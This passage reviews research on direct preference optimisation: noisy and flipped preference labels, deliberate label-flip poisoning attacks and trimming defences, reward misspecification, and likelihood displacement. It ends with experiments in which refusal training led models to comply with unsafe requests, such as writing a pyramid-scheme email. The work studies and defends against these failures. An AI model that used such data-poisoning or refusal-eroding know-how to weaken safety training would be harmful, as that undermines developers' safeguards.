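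Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any such method. Suppose we know the true reward gap d between two responses and must decide from one label whether it was flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27 per cent for a gap of 1 and 10 per cent for a gap of 2.2. Reliably finding every flip among n pairs requires gaps of about log n. For 60,000 pairs, this is a gap of 11, at which fewer than two people in 100,000 would choose the worse response, and few real comparisons are so one-sided.

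In the running example, where the gap is ordinary, 26 of every 100 labels contradict the majority, of which 18 are flips and 8 are honest minority opinions. A method that reversed all 26 would be wrong about the 8 minority opinions, nearly a third of the labels it changed. It would also make a 90 per cent preference look unanimous, and DPO has no finite optimum when preferences are unanimous.

When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10 to 30 per cent of labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose. RW-DPO matched the strongest of the recent methods they compared and beat DPO trained on clean labels. The second result is surprising because RW-DPO is meant only to undo flips. The supposedly clean labels may contain errors, or giving difficult pairs less weight may help whether or not their labels are right.

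### Reversing labels during training

The same question arises with PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which is designed to sort pairs into clean, flipped and tied ones during training. It standardises each pair's βm by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high value counts as evidence of a clean label, a low value of a flip, and a value near zero of a tie. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that discourages any preference, in proportion to this evidence. Training starts with plain DPO and gradually adds the corrections.

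Subtracting the mean can make a pair's value negative even when the model agrees with the label. If the average βm is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair at 0.5 has a standardised value of −1.5, which PLC-DPO treats as evidence of a flip. For this reason, Luo and colleagues do not subtract the mean, so a negative value always means that the model disagrees with the label.

Cho and colleagues flipped 5 to 30 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the altered dataset, and compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. A reward model judged the answers. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 61.9 per cent of comparisons on the Vicuna questions. ROPO, which filters out suspect pairs but never reverses them, won 56.9 per cent. RE-PO, which estimates the probability that each label is right, won 38.8 per cent, and Dr. DPO,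 which guards against worst-case noise, won 33.8 per cent.

A method listed as rDPO came last with 26.9 per cent, but this may not be evidence against the debiased loss, because the method is credited in the list of baselines to Park and colleagues, whose length-penalised loss has a similar name. With only 80 Vicuna questions, each win rate also has a standard error of about 5 points.

Much of PLC-DPO's advantage does not come from repairing the added flips, since it won 66.9 per cent on the same questions without any. It also reversed far more labels than the experimenters had flipped. With 5 per cent of labels flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's training put 27 per cent of the total weight on the flipped state, and this rose to 47 per cent when 30 per cent were flipped. Some of the excess may correct real errors in UltraFeedback. The reversals seem to help, since removing them lowered the average win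 rate on four benchmarks from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the tie state lowered it only to 57.6.

Using a model's own margins to judge preference labels can also reinforce the model's mistakes. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73 per cent of the time. This is well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, but many correctly labelled pairs still received higher flip weights than mislabelled ones.

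### Learning how much to trust each pair

Reweighting labels is a milder correction than reversing them. Qu and colleagues show that weighting labels in favour of a response by g⁺ and labels against it by g⁻ changes DPO's optimal reward gap by log(g⁺/g⁻). In the running example, a ratio of 3.2 would raise the gap from 1.05 to the true 2.20. Nobody knows the right ratio for real pairs, so their method, PACMR-DPO, trains a small network to set the weights from the two responses' implicit rewards.

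Earlier methods of this kind, known as meta-reweighting, trained such a network using a small set of reliable labels. PACMR-DPO needs no reliable labels, because it translates each prompt from English into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the policy prefers the same response under both wordings. This training signal measures consistency, so a model that consistently preferred the wrong response would still score well on it.

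The experiments used Llama-2-7B, trained for one pass with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the same flipped labels. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Method | TL;DR, 20% flips | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% flips | HH-RLHF, 30% | HH-RLHF, 40% |
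|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| IPO | −42 | −29 | −13 | −34 | −23 | −11 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

At every flip rate, plain DPO beat the two methods that set a finite target for the margin, and rDPO beat plain DPO. cDPO also did worse than DPO in both of Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that a model trained for one pass with few trainable weights has little opportunity to memorise individual labels. Excessive caution is then the larger problem, which rDPO corrects and smoothing makes worse. Training for many passes on a small dataset could reverse the ranking.

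PACMR-DPO clearly beat Dr. DPO in only two of the six settings. A much simpler rule, which weights each pair by σ(βm), the model's own probability for the label, came within 4 points of PACMR-DPO in four of the six. PACMR-DPO's learned weights did better in the other two, HH-RLHF at 30 per cent flips (61 points compared with 49) and TL;DR at 40 per cent (50 compared with 37).

The network distinguished flipped pairs from unflipped ones best when few were flipped. On TL;DR with 20 per cent of pairs flipped, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On HH-RLHF with 40 per cent flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, yet PACMR-DPO still beat DPO by 24 points. Little of that gain seems to have come from telling the flipped pairs apart.

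Only cDPO and rDPO require the error rate in advance. ROPO needs a setting for how much of the data to keep. The other methods replace the error rate with settings that the user must still choose: a degree of trust in the data for Dr. DPO, a threshold of disagreement for RW-DPO, and prior weights and temperatures for PLC-DPO. PACMR-DPO uses a confidence threshold for its consistency test, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered the score on TL;DR by 13 points when 20 per cent of the preferences were flipped.

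### When ordinary training withstands the flips

Im and Li ask how many flipped labels DPO, IPO and SLiC can tolerate without correction. They analyse a model that chooses between two one-token answers, and assume that its internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each correct answer. Training stops after a limited number of steps, before the loss has fallen far. They measure the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks incorrectly.

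If the clusters are compact and far apart, this share stays close to zero until the flip rate approaches one half. The gap between one half and the flip rate at which the share starts to rise shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of pairs. For less distinct clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where γ measures how compact the clusters are. The factor (1 − 2ε)² also appears in the guarantee for rDPO, because flips multiply the average signal by 1 − 2ε without reducing the random variation around it.

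Im and Li checked this by fine-tuning Llama models for two passes on statements that do or do not express a given attitude, with 0 to 50 per cent of the preference labels flipped. As the flip rate rose, accuracy fell later for willingness to make acausal trades than for a desire to remove safety precautions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of the two answers were 18.3 apart for the first attitude and 5.1 apart for the second. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated the answers less well for both attitudes and was less robust to flipped labels. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and using a noise-aware method if it is small.

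These results concern only which response the model ranks higher, so the reward gap could still have halved. They also depend on stopping training early, which leaves the model little time to memorise exceptions.

The optimiser can impose a similar restraint. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, leave the DPO loss unchanged and update a parameter only if its gradients agree sufficiently across the batch, which does not require knowing the label error rate. In the basic version of their rule, the square of the average gradient must exceed the variance divided by b − 1, where b is the batch size. Random flips make the gradients of similar pairs disagree, so updates that would memorise a few labels tend to fail this test.

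Litman and Guo trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO after reversing 30 per cent of the UltraFeedback preferences. Over three seeds, the implicit reward's accuracy on clean pairs was 0.566 with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and 0.641 with their own optimiser. With theirs, the implicit rewards also moved about a third as far from their starting values. Accuracy on pairs does not measure the quality of the answers a model writes, and 0.641 is still modest when guessing gives 0.5. Their optimiser would not protect against a bias that annotators share, because the gradients would then agree.

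### Deliberate flips

An attacker can do more damage with the same number of flips by choosing which labels to reverse. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) limit the damage without trying to identify the reversed labels. They consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Let v be the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses. The pair's gradient is −βσ(−βm)v, and reversing the label changes it to βσ(βm)v. Because σ(βm) + σ(−βm) = 1, the change is βv at every stage of training. A defender can therefore calculate before training how much harm each flip could do.

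Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, where K is an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The main test used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of ranked Reddit replies, with 48,000 labels reversed. When the attack reversed the pairs with the largest effect, the trained policy's KL divergence from the clean-data policy was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the most favourable case for trimming, because Trim-K removes exactly the pairs that the attacker changed.

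Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular target policy. Penalising distance from the reference parameters alone gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.118. The guarantee fails if the attacker reverses more than K labels, but setting K too high discards good data for no benefit.

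## When the model cannot represent the reward behind the preferences

Even with unlimited, correctly labelled data, DPO can produce a bad policy if the true reward lies outside the set of rewards that the model can represent. Whether this happens depends partly on which responses appear most often in the comparisons.

### A compromise weighted by comparison counts

Suppose the data compare responses y and y′ n times. Let p be the true probability that y wins and q the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. Gopalan and colleagues show that minimising the expected DPO loss is the same as minimising the sum, over all pairs, of

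n · [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The bracket is the KL divergence between the true and predicted verdicts, which is zero only when q = p. A tabular policy can bring every term to zero, so how often the data compare each pair doesn't matter, as long as comparisons link all the responses. A more limited policy must trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can express, and the comparison counts determine where the projection lands.

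Pukdee and colleagues found the same weighting for preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Here the preferences fit the model, but a compromise is still needed because the policy cannot represent the reward behind them.

### Three responses and one parameter

The paper's counterexample has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. In the reference model θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes A more likely relative to C but makes B less likely relative to C by the same factor, so the policy cannot represent A and B as both better than C.

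Let u = βθ. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are u, −u and 0. The true probability that A beats B is 27 per cent, that A beats C 73 per cent, and that C beats B 12 per cent. The policy predicts σ(2u), σ(u) and σ(u) for these three. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

2n_AB · [σ(2u) − 0.27] + n_AC · [σ(u) − 0.73] + n_BC · [σ(u) − 0.12] = 0.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* notes that DPO, unlike IPO, generally has no closed-form optimum when the sampling distribution is arbitrary, so such a condition has to be solved numerically.

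If the data compared only A with B, the solution would be u = −0.5, and if they compared only B with C, it would be −2. Both solutions correctly make B, the best response, more likely. Comparing only A with C would give u = 1. At β = 2, this means θ = 0.5, and the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.88, and B loses nearly half its probability, becoming the least likely of the three.

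This can happen even when some of the comparisons involve B. At θ = 0, training increases θ if n_AC is greater than 2n_AB + 1.65n_BC. If the other two comparisons are equally common, A against C must make up more than about 65 per cent of the data. This threshold is the same for every β. It is also the same for IPO, because the gradients of both losses at θ = 0 are proportional to the same sum, so IPO's finite target for the margin does not prevent this increase.

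β does affect how much harm results. With 5 comparisons of A with B, 5 of B with C and 50 of A with C, the solution is u = 0.40, so θ = 0.40/β. The average reward is below 1 for every positive θ. It reaches a minimum of about 0.85 near θ = 1 and then climbs back towards 1, because the policy almost always answers A. At β = 0.1, θ is 4 and the average reward is 0.98, which looks harmless next to the reference model's 1. But B now appears about once in 3,000 samples, and a policy with θ = −4 would have earned 1.96.

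### The step that two-stage training would take

If the reward model is accurate, the policy's limits affect only the second stage of RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues analyse this stage for large β, when the policy stays close to the reference model. In their geometric picture, a large β stretches the set of expressible rewards until the part near the reference model is almost flat.

Let g(y) be the derivative of log π(y) with respect to θ at the reference model, which is 1, −1 and 0 for A, B and C. Writing E₀ for an average over the reference model's responses, a small θ changes the expected reward by θ · E₀[r · g] and adds a KL penalty of β · θ² · E₀[g²]/2. The best choice is

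θ = E₀[r · g] / (β · E₀[g²]) = (−1/3) / (2β/3) = −1/(2β).

This makes B more likely, and the comparison counts do not appear in it. With many parameters, the corresponding formula is a natural policy gradient step, which measures distance by how much the model's outputs change rather than how much its weights change.

DPO can produce the same step. When reward differences are small, the bracketed term in DPO's weighted sum is about one-eighth of the squared error in the predicted reward difference. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, minimising the sum amounts to an ordinary least-squares regression of the reward on g, whose slope leads to the formula above. With equal counts in the three-response example, DPO's solution is u = −0.43, close to the two-stage value of −0.5. The values differ because the logistic curve compresses large reward differences.

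A limited policy therefore does little harm by itself when β is large, reward differences are small, and the pairs come from the reference model. The reversal in the counterexample requires comparison counts that its uniform reference model would not produce. Gopalan and colleagues start with pairs sampled from the reference model but then treat the counts as fixed numbers that can take any value.

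Uneven counts are still realistic, because developers often train on responses from other models and a typical dataset compares each response with only one other. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on the same work, stresses that the failures are hard to predict because they depend on the preference data. One would need to know the true reward to tell whether a set of counts is safe.

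Equalising the counts does not always solve the problem either. Suppose the reference model has θ = 2. It then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12, and its average reward is 0.90. With β = 1 and equal counts, DPO lowers θ to about 1.57. The probabilities become 0.80, 0.03 and 0.17, and the average reward drops to 0.87, because most of the probability that A loses goes to C.

### Auxiliary variables for what the policy cannot express

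The two-stage formula also shows which parts of the reward make no difference to a small step. If one adds an amount δ(y) to each response's reward and E₀[δ · g] is zero, the step stays the same. All the additions with this property form what linear algebra calls a null space. In the example they are those that give A and B the same amount, and the true rewards split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−½, ½, 0) + (1½, 1½, 0).

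The first part is the implicit reward of the two-stage solution. The second lies in the null space and records that A and B are both better than C, which a small change in θ cannot bring about. DPO has to fit both parts with θ alone. AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset δ to each response and minimises

−log σ(βm + δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻)),

with the offsets restricted to the null space. The offsets can then account for the second part of the reward and leave θ to fit the first. Since this fits all three comparisons exactly, their counts no longer matter. The offsets serve only during training, and the trained model generates text without them.

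Gopalan and colleagues trained the one-parameter policy with two sets of counts, given here in the order A–B, B–C, A–C.

| Counts | Method | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
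| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

DPO's values of θ match the exact solutions at β = 1, where the large-β approximation is already poor. Maximising the two-stage objective exactly at β = 1 gives θ ≈ −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO therefore finds the approximate optimum, which is only half as far from the reference model as the exact optimum. The approximation leaves out C, whose probability barely changes for small θ but falls from 0.33 to 0.24 by θ = −1. The paper proves that AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to the two-stage solution once β is large enough, but a value of β such as 0.1 allows much larger changes than the proof covers.

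For language models, AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset its own offset δ(y), and g(y) becomes a vector with one entry for each trainable weight. The method can enforce the null-space constraint exactly when there are few trainable weights, but with many it penalises the squared length of the average of δ(y) · g(y) within each batch.

The theory assumes far more possible responses than weights, which is true of all the text a model could write. But a training batch contains only a few responses, and their gradient vectors, each with 8 billion entries, are almost certainly linearly independent. If they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly, and the model can fit any rewards for those responses with a small change in its weights. There is then no misspecification to correct within the batch.

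The implementation keeps the offsets away from zero by adding a small bonus for their size. The offsets can then account for part of a recorded preference that the policy would otherwise have to fit, much as the length term does in the loss of Park and colleagues. This may be useful regularisation, but the proof relies on a different mechanism. The method also needs more memory than DPO because it computes gradients of the reference model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it reserved about 81 gibibytes on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 for DPO.

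### Ranking given answers and writing new ones

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the better of two given responses, and others check the responses it writes. Only the second kind measures what a user would receive, since a model can rank two given responses correctly and still write a third that is worse than both.

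The main test of written answers used Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult exam questions with ten options each. The models were trained on either UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or pairs made from MMLU-Pro, with the correct option as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. DPO-Positive is a variant of DPO that penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

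| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO beat DPO by 12 points after training on UltraFeedback and by 5 points after training on questions like those in the test. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in five of ten subjects, the ones in which the original model had done best (biology, health, economics, history and law), and raised it in the other five. AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

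These gains are large for training on general chat preferences, which teach a model little about chemistry or engineering. The original model scored about 10 per cent in both subjects, no better than guessing. Part of the improvement may therefore come from stating answers in a form the test accepts.

DPO and AuxDPO differed far less in the ranking tests than in the written answers to the same questions. After UltraFeedback training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at ranking a correct option above a wrong one rose by 8 per cent with DPO and 14 per cent with AuxDPO, relative to the original model. Its accuracy on written answers rose by 7 per cent with DPO and 55 per cent with AuxDPO.

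On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses, DPO raised ranking accuracy by 14 per cent and AuxDPO raised it by 32 per cent. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8 per cent, while AuxDPO raised it by 18 per cent. IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO in one case, Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

If limited capacity is the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few weights can change. Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable weights by training only the last quarter, half or three-quarters of a model's layers, and in some runs only the last layer or a small adapter within it. They report that accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable weights but gained little beyond three-quarters of the layers, and that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the most restricted runs. These results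 fit their explanation, but AuxDPO also did better with every weight trainable. An 8-billion-parameter model should then have no trouble expressing rewards for the training pairs, so some other effect probably contributes.

None of the language-model experiments included two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO comes close to the solution it is meant to approximate.

### When two-stage training does better

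The comparison with the two-stage method has so far assumed an accurate reward model. But reward models also make mistakes, especially outside the preference data, as Dai and colleagues found. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and ask which method yields the higher true reward after subtracting the KL penalty, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

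| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can be better |

If neither model is adequate and both can express exactly the same rewards, DPO and two-stage training return the same policy. In the three-response example, a reward model that could express only rewards of the form (t, −t, 0) would learn t = 0.40 from the lopsided data, and the second stage would then choose the same θ as DPO. Two-stage training avoids the reversal only if its reward model can express rewards that the policy cannot.

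Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can do worse than two-stage training, using an example that fits the same one-parameter policy. Suppose A and B both have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and each pair is compared equally often. Comparisons of A with C push θ up and comparisons of B with C push it down equally hard, so DPO stays at the reference model for every β. With an accurate reward model and a β of 0.1, two-stage training would move θ far enough in either direction that the policy would almost never produce C.

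Gopalan and colleagues call this reward degenerate and symmetric, and point out that their own example shows a stronger failure, in which DPO makes the policy worse than the reference model. The symmetric example is still a problem for AuxDPO, because the true reward lies entirely in the null space, so the offsets can fit every comparison and θ stays at zero. AuxDPO recovers the small step that two-stage training would take at large β, which is zero here. A larger step helps only at lower β.

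Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the policy during training, helps in some of these cases. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 1, it would bring θ to about −0.87, near the exact two-stage optimum of −1.0. It would not help in the symmetric example, and Shi and colleagues prove that even a sampling scheme designed to imitate the two-stage objective can leave the policy at the reference model. They also construct a case in which the reward and policy models have the same limits and online DPO beats both other methods.

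A reward model may have an easier task than a policy of the same size, because it scores only finished responses, while the policy has to choose each token according to what is likely to follow it. The ideal choice depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

Shi and colleagues examine how this affects learning from limited data in a task with two-token responses and d features, only k of which affect part of the reward. A reward model that searches for the best k features has an error of about k log d/n after n comparisons. DPO's error cannot shrink faster than about d/n, because its target generally involves all the features. However, the search is hard to carry out when d is large. A method that needs less computation is guaranteed only an error of at most √(k log d/n), which is a weaker bound than d/n once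 n exceeds d². Since the lower limit on DPO's error holds only for n of about d² or more, the theory establishes an advantage over DPO only for the full search.

Their experiments support the broader pattern on a small scale. They used GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, and treated the scores from an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. With the true reward and a weakened policy, two-stage training did better than online DPO. With a weakened reward model, online DPO did better, whether or not the policy was also weakened. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, explicit reward models learned the preferences from fewer examples than DPO's implicit reward did.

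Shi and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons of the two methods as support. They attribute DPO's advantage over PPO in the original film-review experiment to a weak reward model, a GPT-2-large trained for three passes through the data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that had access to the true reward. PPO must have fallen short of the best policy for its reward, which an analysis that assumes perfect optimisation does not account for.

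## Training that makes the preferred response less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it falls by the same amount whether training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 20, or raises the chosen one's by 10 and leaves the rejected one's unchanged. In the first case, the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defining it as a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability while the preference loss also falls. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes its extreme form, in which the probabilities of both responses go to zero.

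### A loss with many minima

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one label preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The loss is then lowest when the margin between these two responses is zero, which with a uniform reference model only requires them to be equally probable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore both minimise the loss, the second as a limiting case. The third response can have any probability from 0 to 1, although no annotator has judged it.

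For any set of comparisons, let u be the vector of log-ratios log(π/π₀), with one coordinate for each combination of prompt and response. Let Q be the matrix whose rows each represent one comparison, with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The margins are the entries of Qu, so the loss depends on the policy only through Qu. Adding to u any vector v in the null space of Q (Qv = 0) therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

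If a policy minimises the loss, adding a null-space vector to its log-probabilities can lower the probabilities of responses in the data. The probabilities then sum to less than one, but raising the probability of a response that appears in no comparison restores the sum without changing any margin. The shift can be any size, so the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on responses outside the data.

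A suitable null-space vector always exists, because lowering the log-probabilities of all of a prompt's responses in the data by the same amount changes no margin. Rafailov and colleagues assume that one exists and suggest that conflicting preferences can supply it, but conflicting preferences aren't needed for this. They matter because, without them, no finite margin minimises DPO's loss on a pair.

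One experiment tracked where the probability goes during training. A small recurrent network learned to choose a path through a tree with three options at each of three steps, which gives 27 paths. It trained first on three demonstrated paths and then on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference data, mostly to a few of them, and the trend was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. One DPO run at β = 0.1 kept much of the probability on the chosen path, but repeated runs distributed it differently, as one would expect of a loss with many solutions.

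### When a training step lowers the chosen response

The null-space result shows that the loss permits displacement. Whether training produces it depends on how the model's weights link one response to another. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of log π(y⁺) and log π(y⁻) with respect to those weights. A small step of gradient descent on one pair moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻, which changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

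‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻.

The same step changes the margin in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely, even as the margin grows, whenever g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². This can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the corresponding guarantees. The chosen response becomes more likely if its gradient is the longer one. Otherwise, the rejected response becomes less likely, and the chosen one may too.

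Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the supervised training that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues found it in a setting without most of these factors. They asked OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B whether they agreed with a statement, and trained each model for 100 steps on one prompt with a pair of one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". Displacement also occurred with IPO and in models trained without the supervised stage.

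These figures are the largest falls between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, and some of the falls were temporary. In four of the six combinations of model and answers that the paper highlights, the chosen token was more probable after 100 steps than at the start. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points after five steps of training on "No" over "Never", but by the end the tokens that had gained probability were variants of "no". However, ordinary DPO training uses each pair only once or twice, so it could stop while the wrong answer is still more probable than the right one.

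The opposite answer can become more likely because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a hidden vector h and scores each possible next token by the dot product of h with that token's vector. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels, so the step raises the score of any token whose vector points in the direction of the difference.

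Suppose each vector has a single entry: 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The entry for "No" is 1 higher than the entry for "Never", so training to prefer "No" increases h. If the probabilities start at 10 per cent for "Yes", 60 for "No" and 30 for "Never", and h rises by 0.5, "No" goes from twice as likely as "Never" to 3.3 times as likely, so the loss falls. But the probability of "No" also falls, from 60 to 39 per cent, while "Never" drops to 12 per cent and "Yes" rises to 49.

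Training also changes the token vectors, and that part of the update helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden representation h stays fixed, training on a single pair of tokens can never make the chosen one less likely. Displacement in this setting therefore comes from changes to h, which all the tokens share. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a milder effect of such sharing, in which one step of training on a pair also made responses similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed in likelihood. When the rejected response is similar to the chosen one, the same spillover can push the chosen response's likelihood down.

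### A score for pairs that cause displacement

Longer responses involve a hidden vector for every token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, of a pair is

H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The score has the form of the gradient condition with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training. Razin and colleagues derived the score by treating hidden vectors as freely adjustable and setting many coefficients to one. On average, just over 69 per cent of those coefficients were positive, so the score is an approximation that needs testing.

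In one experiment, researchers ranked preference pairs from UltraFeedback by a similarity score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two other similarity measures, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses.

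Response length may explain part of this success. The hidden vectors of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a pair tends to score high when the rejected response is much longer than the chosen one. The total log-probability that a response can gain or lose also depends on its length. To filter data, Razin and colleagues switched to a length-corrected version of the score.

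### Refusal training that produced compliance

The most damaging result comes from models that Razin and colleagues trained to refuse unsafe requests. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt. They always labelled a refusal as preferred over a response that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, they used a small reward model to choose the preferred one. Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals.

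After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The chosen responses' average log-probability fell by 48 nats in Llama and 59 in Gemma. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama originally produced two nearly identical refusals, but after training it wrote the email.

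Training on a correctly ranked pair of refusals can make a model comply instead, because the pair doesn't include the preference that matters to the developer, which is for refusing over complying. When both refusals open with the same words, those words add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel out of the margin, so the loss doesn't penalise the model for making them less likely. The update that separates the rest of the two refusals also changes weights that produce the opening. Once a different opening becomes likely, a compliant answer can follow.

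The labels on these pairs also carried little information, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. DPO treats these labels as real preferences and keeps widening the margin. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise links displacement to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference signal, and argues that such pairs can be informative even if they are unsuitable for a margin-based loss.

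The learning rate may partly explain the size of the drop. Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate at which the training loss still fell over the run, ten times the rate in the summarisation sweep.

Filtering solved the problem in this setting, but it required discarding most of the pairs. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, or about 18 pairs, prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses did. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

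Even after filtering, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 28 nats in the Llama model and 46 in the Gemma model. With the supervised loss, it rose by 29 and 20. Filtering increased refusals most but left much of the displacement in place, so the harm depended on where the probability went, not only on how much the chosen responses lost. Pairs in which both responses refused or both complied tended to have high scores, so filtering favoured pairs with one refusal and one compliant response. Lowering the probability of the compliant response moves the model towards refusal even if the refusal in the pair also becomes less likely.

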